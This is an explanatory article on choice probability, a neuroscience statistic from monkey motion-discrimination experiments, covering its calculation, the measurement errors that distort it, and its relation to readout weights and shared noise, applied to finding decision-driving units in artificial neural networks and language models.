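# Choice probability as a way to find the units that drive decisions in artificial networks

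## What is choice probability?

An artificial neural network that chooses between two answers, such as left or right, does so using hundreds or many thousands of internal units. Researchers who want to understand or correct the network often need to know which units drive the decision. Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem in brains for decades, and one of their tools is a statistic called choice probability (CP). It measures how well a single neuron's activity predicts which of two choices an animal makes when the stimulus is the same every time. A CP of 0.5 means the neuron's activity is unrelated to the choice, and a CP of 1 means the activity is always higher before one particular choice than before the other.

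Looking for units that respond to the input does little to identify the ones that drive a network's decisions, because many units may respond. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train networks to watch a noisy video of dots and report whether the dots were moving left or right. After training, about 75% of the units in an early layer tracked the motion from moment to moment. In a later layer, which carries information forward in time, about 73% of the units built up their activity at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion. Any of these units might contribute to the decision or just hold a copy of the motion signal that has no effect on the answer.

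The dots task comes from experiments on monkeys, and so does CP.

### The moving-dots experiment

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) named choice probability in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*. In their task, a monkey kept its eyes on a small spot while a patch of dots moved on a screen for two seconds. Two targets then lit up, one for each possible direction, and the monkey looked at one to report the direction, earning a drop of water or juice if it was correct. Some of the dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random positions. The difficulty depended on the share that moved together, called the coherence. At 0% coherence there was no correct answer, but the monkey still had to choose.

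Meanwhile, an electrode recorded one neuron in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to motion. For each neuron, the researchers put the dots in the part of the visual field that the neuron covers and moved them along the axis that excited it most. The direction that made the neuron fire more was its "preferred" direction, and the opposite was its "null" direction. The full sample was 299 neurons from four monkeys.

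The method needs weak stimuli, because when the motion is obvious, the monkey gives the same answer nearly every time, which leaves nothing to compare. Parker (2013) notes in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* that CP cannot be measured unless the behaviour varies while the stimulus stays the same.

### The terms, in brains and in artificial networks

A *unit* is one neuron in a brain or one activation value (a number that a layer passes on) in an artificial network. A *trial* is one presentation of a stimulus, or one run of a network on an input, that ends in a choice.

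A *fixed stimulus* is one that stays the same across all the trials in a comparison. Britten and colleagues usually kept the direction and coherence of the motion the same but placed the individual dots afresh on each trial. Artificial networks need some variation of this kind, because many of them produce identical activity whenever the input is identical. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, held the strength of the visual evidence constant while varying irrelevant details of the image, such as the exact positions of its elements. Those details caused the variation in their models' decisions at a given strength, whereas much of the variation in a monkey's decisions comes from noise in its nervous system.

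The *decision variable* is the continuous quantity that is compared with a threshold to give the choice. For the dots task, Britten and colleagues pictured a comparison between two pools of MT neurons that prefer opposite directions. Researchers cannot read this quantity directly from a brain, but they can read something close to it from a language model, which assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next piece of text. When two answers are permitted, the difference between their logits shows which answer the model is more likely to give and by how much. Kumaran and colleagues treat this difference as a readout of the decision variable. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, use the same kind of difference for a choice between the digits "2" and "3" in the language model Gemma-2-9B.

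A *readout weight* states how strongly a unit's activity counts in the decision variable. In the simplest model the decision variable $d$ is a weighted sum of the activities $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of $n$ units:

$$d = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The choice is A when $d$ exceeds the threshold and B otherwise. A unit with $w_i = 0$ is a *bystander*, meaning that its activity has no effect on the choice. In a brain the weights are unknown, and much of the interest in CP comes from the hope of learning something about them. In an artificial network, some of the weights may be directly readable. For example, each of the nine trained circuits in *History-bearing thalamocortical signals reconstruct and redirect later decisions in a circuit model* (2026) computes its decision output as a weighted combination of the firing rates of 500 units. But these output weights cover only the last step,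 because the 500 units also feed one another, and in a deep network most units reach the output only through later layers. For such units, the readout weight has to include every route from the unit to the decision variable, so it can't simply be looked up.

*Noise correlation* is the correlation between two units' trial-to-trial variability at a fixed stimulus. Two neurons have a positive noise correlation if they tend to fire above their own averages on the same trials. Parker cites measurements of 0.15 to 0.18 for pairs of neurons during the dots task. Noise correlation in an artificial network is calculated the same way, using activation values instead of firing rates. It will often be nonzero because units in the same layer share many inputs.

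"Choice probability" has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first. Kumaran and colleagues use the term for the probability that a model picks a given option, as do Bianco and Shiller. That probability describes the model's behaviour and doesn't involve any internal unit.

### Calculating it by hand

To compute a unit's CP, take a set of trials with one fixed stimulus and sort them by the choice that followed. Let $r_A$ be the unit's activity on a random trial that ended in choice A, and $r_B$ its activity on a random trial that ended in choice B. Then

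$$\mathrm{CP} = P(r_A > r_B) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_A = r_B)$$

Suppose the unit's activity was 5, 7 and 8 on three trials before choice A, and 4, 5 and 6 on three trials before choice B. Matching each A trial with each B trial gives nine pairs. A pair scores 1 if the A trial has the higher activity, 0 if the B trial does, and 0.5 if they tie.

| | B trial: 4 | B trial: 5 | B trial: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
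| **A trial: 5** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **A trial: 7** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A trial: 8** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores add up to 7.5, so CP = 7.5/9 ≈ 0.83. (Six trials are far too few for a real estimate.)

The literature more often uses an equivalent definition of CP, the area under an ROC curve from signal detection theory. The curve shows how well activity predicts the choice if we predict A whenever activity reaches a cut-off. It plots the share of A trials that reach the cut-off against the share of B trials that do, for every cut-off from high to low. In the example, two of the three A trials and no B trials reach a cut-off of 7. Lowering the cut-off to 6 adds one B trial, and lowering it to 5 adds the last A trial and a second B trial. The curve runs through (0, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1) before it ends at (1, 1), and the area under it is again 0.83.

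Britten and colleagues describe an observer who sees the firing rates from two trials, one for each choice, and must work out which trial led to which choice. CP is the observer's success rate. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* gives a looser version, in which the observer predicts the choice on a single trial from the firing rate on that trial. This version is convenient but slightly overstates how well the observer can predict single trials. If the firing rates for the two choices follow normal distributions with equal spread, and both choices are equally common, a CP of 0.55 lets the observer predict about 53.5% of single trials correctly.

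CP depends only on the rank order of the activities, so it does not matter whether a unit's values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. A CP below 0.5 means that the unit is more active before choice B. In the monkey experiments, choice A is by convention the neuron's preferred direction, so a CP below 0.5 means that the neuron fired more when the monkey decided against that direction. For a unit in an artificial network, an experimenter can define a preference in the same way, from the unit's response to clear stimuli, or can call the same answer A for every unit. With a fixed label, a CP of 0.3 indicates as strong a relation to the choice as a CP of 0.7.

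### Why a weak correlation counted as evidence

The average CP in MT was about 0.55. Pooled over all neurons, it was 0.557 for motion in the preferred direction, 0.553 at zero coherence and 0.534 for motion in the null direction. The average neuron fired about 7% more on trials that ended in a choice of its preferred direction. In each condition, only 25 to 29% of neurons had a CP that differed reliably from 0.5. But 195 of the 229 reliable values were above 0.5, and chance was very unlikely to explain the effect across the whole sample.

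Britten and colleagues interpreted this small effect as a sign that MT neurons contribute to the decision, since something other than the stimulus must explain why choices differ when the stimulus is the same. Suppose that a neuron which prefers leftward motion has a positive weight toward a "left" choice. When it happens to fire a little more than usual, the decision variable shifts slightly to the left, so over many trials "left" choices follow high firing more often than low firing. This account predicts a weak relation if the decision draws on many neurons, whereas values near 1 would have meant that a handful of cells determine the choice. It was more surprising that the effect could be detected at all, because, as Parker points out, a block of cortex about the size of a single column may hold 100,000 to 150,000 neurons, and the electrode picks out one of them. The effect is detectable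 largely because of shared noise, since the firing of a neuron whose noise is common to many others varies with that of the whole pool.

Control experiments made this interpretation more persuasive. To test whether chance differences in the dots had pushed neuron and monkey in the same direction, the researchers mixed ordinary trials with trials that repeated exactly the same dots. They found no detectable difference in CP across the 24 neurons tested this way. In 33 cases they moved the dots away from the area that the neuron covers, and CP fell to slightly below 0.5. When they turned the axis of motion by roughly a right angle, which made the neuron less useful for the judgment, CP fell but stayed above 0.5. A contribution to the decision would produce this pattern, but a general rise in alertness would not obviously do so.

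The controls cannot exclude a neuron that carries the right kind of signal and shares noise with the neurons that influence the decision, but has no influence of its own. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, confirmed in simulations that such a neuron can show a CP away from 0.5 even with zero weight. Other researchers now trace part of the effect to signals that travel back from the decision to the sensory neurons, and *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes the interpretation as having "grown murkier" over the past decade. Parker treats the correlation as a minimal requirement for considering a neuron a candidate for a role in a judgment, since there is little reason to keep looking for that role without it.

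### Three questions about a unit

It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does the unit respond to the stimulus?
- Does the unit predict the choice when the stimulus is fixed?
- Does changing the unit's activity change the choice?

*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of neural codes on these distinctions. CP measures only how well neural activity predicts choice when the stimulus is fixed.

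Pooling trials with different stimuli can make a response to the stimulus look like a prediction of the choice. Suppose a unit that plays no part in the decision has an activity of 10 whenever the dots move right and 0 whenever they move left, and the network answers correctly 90% of the time in both directions. Comparing the pooled trials by choice gives 0.90, because "right" answers mostly follow rightward motion. Within either stimulus, the unit's activity never varies, so every pair of trials is a tie and CP is exactly 0.5.

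To show that a neuron influences a choice rather than just predicting it, an experimenter has to intervene. Panzeri and colleagues describe a neuron that only receives a copy of a signal that other neurons send on to the decision. Its activity would track the stimulus and predict the choice at a fixed stimulus, but changing its activity would not affect the choice. Recordings of this neuron alone cannot reveal that it has no effect. If an experimenter sets the neuron's activity directly, other neurons no longer determine it, so any remaining relation with the choice must come from the neuron's effect on the choice. In artificial networks, the usual interventions are ablation, which switches a unit off, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's activations.

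Work on language models shows that activity can carry information about the input without having much effect on the output. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied five models that had to copy a web address or an IP address out of a prompt. They ranked units by how much information their activity carried about the type of prompt, and again by how much removing each unit hurt the correct answer. The two rankings had the same top unit in only one of the five models. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations, on six sizes of the Pythia language model at eight stages of training. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the earliest stage, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in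 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. Xun tried only the simplest kind of push, at a single site, so other interventions might work better.

Single units can still matter a lot. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one neuron in a model that answers questions about the capitals of US states. Changing that neuron's strength switches the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

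Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, a unit may not help produce the correct choice. Panzeri and colleagues give the example of two neurons that both fire earlier for a green stimulus than for a blue one. The sum of their firing times identifies the colour, but suppose the rest of the brain has access only to the difference between them. Each neuron then responds to the stimulus, predicts the choice when the stimulus is fixed, and would alter the choice if an experimenter shifted its timing. The animal still performs at chance, because this difference carries no information about the colour.

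## What can distort the measured value?

Some errors in CP come from how researchers sort and combine trials, and are unrelated to cause and effect. These errors matter a great deal in a search through thousands of units, because an error alone can put a unit at the top of the list.

### Pooling different stimuli

In the earlier moving-dots example, a unit that only tracked the stimulus had a pooled CP of 0.90, the same as the network's accuracy. The two values match for a reason. Suppose a network sees two stimuli equally often and chooses A on 80% of stimulus 1 trials and 20% of stimulus 2 trials. One of its units is always more active for stimulus 1, and the unit's small variations within each stimulus are unrelated to the choice.

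Stimulus 1 then accounts for 80% of the A trials and 20% of the B trials. If we draw one A trial and one B trial at random from the pooled data:

- With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the A trial comes from stimulus 1 and the B trial from stimulus 2, so the A trial has the higher activity.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, it is the other way round, and the A trial has the lower activity.
- With probability 0.32, both come from the same stimulus, and the A trial is higher half the time.

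The pooled CP is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If we replace 80% and 20% with $p$ and $1-p$, the sum becomes $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$. So if A is the right answer to stimulus 1, a unit that separates the stimuli perfectly has a pooled CP equal to the network's accuracy, whatever its role in the decision.

Units that separate the stimuli less well are also affected. If the average responses to the two stimuli differ by one standard deviation, the pooled CP in this example is about 0.66, much further from 0.5 than the MT average of about 0.55. The same error can affect linear probes trained across many different prompts.

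Calculating CP separately for each stimulus solves this problem, but the stimulus can still affect the result through how the choices are labelled. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) used partial correlations to separate a neuron's relation to the choice from its relation to the stimulus, the direction of self-motion. In some neurons the two had opposite signs. Such a neuron might fire more for rightward motion but also more before "left" choices. Its CP relative to its preferred direction should be below 0.5, yet many of these neurons had values above 0.5. This can happen when an experimenter works out the preferred direction from average responses, because most rightward trials end in "right" choices, so the averages include some of the choice signal. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural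 populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) avoided the problem by labelling the choices "right" and "left" for every neuron.

### Combining stimuli after z-scoring

Analyzing each stimulus separately leaves few trials in each comparison. Neuroscientists therefore often z-score a unit's activity within each stimulus, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then pool the z-scores from all stimuli and compute a single "grand CP".

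Kang and Maunsell (2012) showed that this method underestimates choice probability when choices are unbalanced. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) explains that this happens because a unit's mean response to a stimulus also depends on how often each choice occurred.

Suppose a unit averages 12 spikes before choice A and 10 before choice B, for both stimuli. With stimulus 1, 90% of the choices are A, so the mean across all trials is 11.8. After subtracting this mean, the A trials average +0.2 and the B trials −1.8. With stimulus 2, 10% of the choices are A, so the mean is 10.2 and the averages become +1.8 and −0.2. When the data are pooled, most A trials come from stimulus 1 and most B trials from stimulus 2, so the average gap between A and B trials is 0.72 spikes instead of 2. If the spike count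 has a standard deviation of 8 before each choice, the true CP is 0.57, but the grand CP calculated from the pooled data is about 0.53.

The loss occurs because the balance of choices differs between the stimuli. If 90% of choices were A for both stimuli, the same shift would apply to all trials and CP would not change. Kang and Maunsell's corrected version gives the two choices equal weight when estimating the mean and standard deviation. In the example, the centre becomes 11 for both stimuli and the gap of 2 returns. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues used this "balanced" z-scoring and included only stimuli for which the animal had made each choice at least three times.

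### Unbalanced choices at a single stimulus

Unbalanced choices also affect CP when there is only one stimulus, and here they push it away from 0.5. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, derived the size of the effect for a decision variable that follows a normal distribution and is compared with a threshold. If $p$ is the share of trials ending in choice A, the distance of CP from 0.5 is larger than it would be with even choices by a factor of about

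$$h(p) = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p)\right]^2\right)}{4p(1-p)}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The factor $h(p)$ is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 1.04 at 0.7, 1.10 at 0.8 and 1.22 at 0.9, and it is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A unit with a CP of 0.55 under even choices would have a CP of about 0.561 when 90% of choices are A. Dividing a measured CP's distance from 0.5 by $h(p)$ gives the corrected distance.

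The effect occurs because the rarer choice comes only from extreme values of the decision variable. With even choices, the average decision variable on A trials is 1.6 standard deviations above the average on B trials. When 90% of choices are A ($p = 0.9$), the gap is 1.95, because the B trials come from the lowest tenth of the distribution. Any unit whose activity correlates with the decision variable also shows a proportionally larger gap.

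In Haefner's simulations, the approximation's error was below 0.5% for $p$ up to 0.9, far smaller than the uncertainty of typical measurements. Haefner also notes that the result is compatible with Kang and Maunsell's, because imbalance raises the true CP at each stimulus, while ordinary z-scoring lowers the estimate that combines the stimuli.

### How CP changes with the stimulus in MT

Chicharro and colleagues looked for this effect in the recordings of Britten and colleagues, who had found no significant change in CP with motion strength. The original analysis averaged CP over all the neurons available at each motion strength. This could hide the effect, because CP is predicted to rise for neurons with a CP above 0.5 and fall for the rest. Different neurons also contributed at different motion strengths, so differences between neurons could mimic or hide an effect of the stimulus.

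The reanalysis sorted the trials of each of 251 neurons into five bins by how often the monkey chose the preferred direction. Only 107 neurons had enough trials of both choices in every bin. In the 74 whose average choice probability (CP) was above 0.5, CP rose as the choices became more one-sided (p = 0.0006, against simulated data with a constant CP). In the 33 whose average was below 0.5, the predicted fall was not significant (p = 0.26), but this group was smaller and its values were closer to 0.5, so the test had less power.

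The rise was larger than the threshold alone would produce. Reviewers of that paper noted that in the 48 neurons with the clearest U-shaped pattern, CP was close to 0.65 when about 10% of choices were for the preferred direction. The theory gives about 0.58, so dividing by $h(p)$ would remove only part of the change in these neurons.

In a smaller group of neurons, CP rose when the motion was in the preferred direction and fell when it was in the opposite direction. Chicharro and colleagues explain this by fluctuations in gain, a factor that scales the firing of many neurons up or down together from trial to trial. When gain is high, these neurons all fire more and the evidence has more influence on the choice, so extra firing goes with more choices of whichever direction the motion favours. When that is the opposite of a neuron's preferred direction, the effect can push CP below 0.5.

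Within this group, neurons with more variable gain tended to have steeper changes in CP (r = 0.58), as predicted. But the predicted slopes were more than ten times too steep, perhaps because the model assumed that one gain factor applied to every neuron.

A grand CP hides how CP varies between stimuli. A neuron with a CP of 0.6 for one stimulus and 0.4 for another can average 0.5 and appear unrelated to the choice. Two units can also get different grand CPs just because the experimenter tested them with different mixes of stimuli. It is safer to report CP separately for each stimulus, along with the share of each choice. In an artificial network, an experimenter can often adjust the stimulus until the choices are nearly even and then collect many trials at that setting.

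### Too few trials and too many units

For a unit with no relation to the choice, the standard error of CP over $K$ trials is about

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{12\,K\,p(1-p)}}$$

When choices are evenly split, the standard error of choice probability (CP) is 0.058 for 100 trials and 0.006 for 10,000. It is larger when choices are unbalanced. Chicharro and colleagues give the example of 30 trials with 90% of choices going one way, which leaves about three trials of the other choice and a standard error of 0.18. Even with balanced choices, it takes roughly 1,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a CP of 0.55 in one unit at the usual significance level of 0.05.

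Searching a network adds the problem of multiple comparisons. If a researcher tests 10,000 units at p < 0.05 and none of them is related to the choice, about 500 will still pass. The table shows how far above 0.5 a unit's CP must be to pass when the two choices are equally common. The limits below 0.5 are equally far from it. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

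| Trials | Standard error | CP needed for one test | CP needed for 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

With 100 trials, every false positive has a CP of at least 0.61 or at most 0.39, so it looks stronger than the average MT neuron. If the units vary independently, the highest CP among 10,000 irrelevant units will be around 0.72. Ranking units by CP does not solve this, because with so few trials the top of the ranking may consist mostly of units that scored high by chance. More trials help, and so does measuring the selected units again on fresh trials, where selection no longer biases their CPs.

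The Bonferroni correction is strict and can miss many real effects. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected units. At a rate of 5%, a list of 200 units should contain, on average, about ten false positives or fewer.

Permutation tests give p-values without assuming that activity follows any particular distribution. In *Role of Medio-Dorsal Frontal and Posterior Parietal Neurons during Auditory Detection Performance*, a study of recordings from rats, the researchers randomly assigned trial labels 2,000 times and recalculated CP each time. They counted a measured CP as significant if it fell outside the 95% limits of the shuffled values.

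A permutation test should shuffle choices only among trials with the same stimulus. In the pooled example above, shuffling across both stimuli would give CPs close to 0.5, so the false CP of 0.80 would look highly significant.

Using too few shuffles can also make it impossible for any unit to pass the test. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005, but the Bonferroni limit for 10,000 units is 0.000005. One solution is to apply each shuffled set of choices to all units at once and record the largest distance from 0.5 that any unit reaches. A unit passes if its distance with the unshuffled choices exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method needs far fewer shuffles and allows for correlations between units.

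### Drift and earlier choices

An ordinary permutation test relies on trials with the same stimulus being interchangeable. This may not hold if activity and choices both change over time. Suppose a unit's activity is low in the first half of a session and high in the second, while the share of A choices rises from 30% to 70%. Even if activity and choice are unrelated within each half, CP over the whole session is 0.70. The calculation is the same as for pooled stimuli, with time in place of the stimulus.

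Lueckmann, Macke and Nienborg (2018), in *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?*, tested whether dependencies between trials could explain choice probability (CP) in 75 neurons from V2, an early visual area. Two monkeys judged whether a disc of dots stood in front of its surround or behind it. A neuron's spike count on one trial helped to predict its count on the next (the correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.37), and the monkeys tended to switch from their previous answer. On trials with no correct answer, the previous choice predicted the current one better (0.609, on the same scale as CP) than the neuron's activity did (0.564).

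But CP hardly changed when the researchers subtracted the part of each spike count predicted by choice history. They also simulated neurons whose CP came entirely from earlier trials. The same kind of correction lowered the average CP of these neurons to 0.5, so the method would probably have revealed a large effect of choice history. One possible explanation is that the decision compares two pools of neurons that drift together, so the drift cancels out.

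*Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex* reports an average choice probability of 0.544 before an ambiguous picture appeared, in sessions where the monkey was biased towards one of the two interpretations. The neurons could not yet have been responding to the picture, so this result gives some reason for caution when interpreting choice probability, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.024).

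An artificial network with fixed weights has no drift or choice history if the experimenter resets its internal state before every trial. Either can appear if the network is still learning, if a recurrent network runs from one trial to the next without a reset, or if a language model answers several questions in one conversation. Researchers can then limit the effect of drift by comparing and shuffling trials within short blocks, and remove the influence of the previous choice by comparing only trials that followed the same choice.

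## What determines a unit's choice probability?

A unit's CP depends on how strongly the unit counts in the decision and on the noise it shares with every other unit, so it would not directly measure the unit's contribution even with unlimited trials and no errors in sorting them. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues derived the exact relationship for the standard model of a simple decision in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (2013). Earlier work had relied on computer simulations that assumed very specific patterns of noise correlation, which made the results hard to generalize, as Wohrer and Machens point out in *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* (2013).

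### From readout weights to choice correlation

In the standard model, the decision variable $d$ is the weighted sum of $n$ activities described earlier, and $\theta$ is its threshold. One reason for placing the decision outside the sensory neurons, given by Leon and Shadlen (1998), is that these neurons stop responding when the stimulus disappears, but a decision can persist.

When the stimulus is fixed, each unit's activity still varies around its average. The noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this variability. Its entry $\Sigma_{kk}$ is the variance of unit $k$, and $\Sigma_{kj}$ is the covariance of units $k$ and $j$, which has the same sign as their noise correlation.

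The first step is to find how unit $k$ varies with the decision variable. Since $d$ is a sum, the covariance is a sum too:

$$\mathrm{cov}(r_k, d) = w_1 \Sigma_{k1} + w_2 \Sigma_{k2} + \dots + w_n \Sigma_{kn}$$

The term $w_k \Sigma_{kk}$ is the unit's own contribution, and the other terms come from units that share noise with it. In matrix notation, the sum is $(\Sigma \mathbf{w})_k$, the $k$-th entry of the product of the matrix $\Sigma$ and the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$.

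A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The variance of unit $k$ is $\Sigma_{kk}$. The variance of $d$ is $\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{w}$, which adds up $w_i w_j \Sigma_{ij}$ over all pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. The *choice correlation* of unit $k$, meaning the correlation between its activity and the decision variable at a fixed stimulus, is therefore

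$$C_k = \frac{(\Sigma \mathbf{w})_k}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{kk}\; \mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{w}}}$$

The weights appear here only after $\Sigma$ mixes them, so a unit's choice correlation can differ greatly from its weight. Suppose a network has two units, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Unit 1 has a weight of 1, and unit 2 has a weight of −0.5.

- The covariance of unit 1 with $d$ is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
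- The covariance of unit 2 with $d$ is 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.
- The variance of $d$ is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75.

The choice correlations are 0.75/√0.75 ≈ 0.87 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, even though raising unit 2's activity by 1 would lower $d$ by 0.5. A network could learn these weights if only unit 1 responds to the stimulus, because subtracting half of unit 2's activity then removes some of the noise from unit 1.

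Bystander units have no weight in the decision, but their choice correlation is nonzero if they share noise with units that do have weight. Parker concludes from the analysis by Haefner and colleagues that even a large choice probability is better evidence of which other neurons a neuron is connected to than of whether it is on the pathway to the decision.

### From choice correlation to CP

The second step converts $C_k$ into a CP. It assumes that $r_k$ and $d$ have a joint normal distribution and that the two choices are equally common, so the average of $d$ equals the threshold.

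Take two independent trials, 1 and 2. CP is the chance that the unit is more active on trial 1, given that trial 1 ended in choice A and trial 2 in choice B. This is the probability that three quantities are all positive,

$$r_k^{(1)} - r_k^{(2)}, \qquad d^{(1)} - \theta, \qquad \theta - d^{(2)},$$

divided by the probability that the last two are positive, which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A standard result, called the orthant probability, gives the chance that three Gaussian variables with averages of zero are all positive:

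$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4\pi}\left(\arcsin\rho_{12} + \arcsin\rho_{13} + \arcsin\rho_{23}\right)$$

Each $\rho$ is the correlation between two of the variables. If all three are independent, the formula gives 1/8, as three coin tosses would.

The difference in activity between the trials has twice the variance of a single trial, so its correlation with $d^{(1)}$ is $C_k/\sqrt{2}$. Its correlation with $\theta - d^{(2)}$ is the same, because both contain trial 2 with a minus sign. The last two quantities come from different trials, so their correlation is 0. Putting these values into the formula and dividing by 1/4 gives

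$$\mathrm{CP}_k = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{C_k}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\pi}\,C_k$$

Chicharro and colleagues refer to an equivalent arctangent form of the result. In the two-unit example, the CPs are 0.92 and 0.5. In the approximation on the right, CP is about 0.5 plus 0.45 times the choice correlation. This is very close for the small correlations typical of single neurons, and even at $C_k = 0.5$ it gives 0.725 instead of 0.730. If choices are unbalanced, the distance from 0.5 grows by the factor $h(p)$ described earlier.

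A CP of 0.55, roughly the average in MT, corresponds to a choice correlation of 0.11, so such a neuron's activity accounts for only about 1.2% (0.11 squared) of the variance of the decision variable.

In an artificial network, an experimenter who can read $d$ from the logits can calculate $C_k$ directly. This is also more efficient than estimating it through CP, which uses only which side of the threshold $d$ fell on. When the correlation is weak, CP takes about 1.6 times as many trials to reach the same precision.

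### Why high CPs in large pools require shared noise

Suppose the decision variable $d$ sums the responses of 1,000 units with equal weights and equal variances. If their noise is independent, each unit covaries with $d$ only through its own contribution. The choice correlation is then $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$, and every unit has a CP of about 0.51. An experimenter would need about 13,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference from 0.5 in one unit at the 0.05 level.

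Now suppose every pair of units has a noise correlation of 0.1. If we set the variances and weights to 1, a unit's own contribution is still 1, but each of the other 999 units adds 0.1. The total is 100.9, about 99% of which comes from other units. With $n$ units and a common noise correlation $c$, the formula becomes

$$C_k = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

which is about 0.32 in this example. Every unit now has a CP of about 0.64, and about 130 trials are enough to detect it. Nothing has changed in the way the network reads the units.

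| Units in the pool | CP, independent noise | CP, noise correlation 0.01 | CP, noise correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.644 | 0.650 | 0.699 |
| 100 | 0.545 | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| 1,000 | 0.514 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.545 | 0.644 |

With independent noise, CP falls towards 0.5 as the pool grows. With shared noise it levels off, because $C_k$ approaches $\sqrt{c}$. Because of the square root, even very weak correlations have a large effect. A noise correlation of $c = 0.01$ would be hard to notice in any single pair of units, but it keeps CP from falling below about 0.545, however large the pool is.

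If noise is independent across units, a unit's choice correlation is proportional to $w_k$ times its standard deviation, and the squares of all the choice correlations add up to 1, even when the weights are unequal. A CP of 0.55 corresponds to a squared choice correlation of 0.0123, so at most 81 units can have a CP of 0.55 or more, however large the network is. The MT recordings averaged about 0.55 across neurons drawn from a far larger population, so independent noise combined with a purely feedforward readout cannot explain them.

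However, independent noise would be ideal for finding the units that drive a decision. A unit with zero weight would have a CP of exactly 0.5, and ranking units by how far their CPs are from 0.5 would rank them by the size of their weights, adjusted for how much each unit varies.

Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996) reached the conclusion about shared noise through simulation in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses to visual motion*. They drew responses from their MT recordings, averaged them within pools, and simulated decisions by comparing the averages. The model had to reproduce three findings at once: how well the monkeys detected weak motion, how strongly single neurons varied with the choice, and how weakly pairs of neurons were correlated. It matched them best with pools of at least 100 weakly correlated neurons.

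The formula explains why the simulations gave a minimum number of neurons rather than an exact one. If the noise correlation is 0.1, the average of 100 neurons has a standard deviation 0.33 times that of one neuron, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 0.316 times. Beyond about 100 neurons, neither the accuracy of the decision nor the CPs change much. With independent noise, the average of 10,000 neurons would have a standard deviation 0.01 times that of one neuron.

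The simulations also needed noise after the pooling. This noise increases the variance of $d$ but not any unit's covariance with $d$, so it lowers every CP. If it had the same variance as the pooled signal, it would divide all choice correlations by $\sqrt{2}$. Shadlen and colleagues found that this noise was small compared with the noise of a single neuron.

### When shared noise cancels out

Shared noise raises CP only if it reaches the decision variable. In the moving-dots task, the model decision compares two pools that prefer opposite directions, so one pool has positive weights and the other negative. Noise common to all the neurons raises both pools equally and drops out of the comparison. Haefner notes that for two large, uniform pools, CP depends only on the difference between the average noise correlation within a pool, $c_{\text{within}}$, and the average correlation between the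 pools, $c_{\text{between}}$. The choice correlation is

$$C_k \approx \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{within}} - c_{\text{between}}}{2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.15 within the pools and zero between them, CP is 0.62, well above the average in MT. A difference of only 0.025 between the two correlations would give a CP of 0.55. Real pools are less uniform, which may explain part of the gap between 0.62 and the MT average. Shadlen and colleagues had to include neurons with a wider range of sensitivities than those they recorded, presumably because many neurons in the pools respond best to other stimuli. Such neurons plausibly share less noise with the rest.

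The weights also matter, as simulations by Gu and colleagues show. They divided 1,000 model neurons into two groups of 500, with shared noise within each group but none between them. They fixed the first group's weight at 1 and varied the second group's weight from 0 to 1. The second group's CPs rose with its weight. When the decoder treated these neurons' firing as evidence against their preferred direction, their CPs fell below 0.5. CP was informative about the weights here because the noise correlations were arranged so that neither group could inherit a CP from the other.

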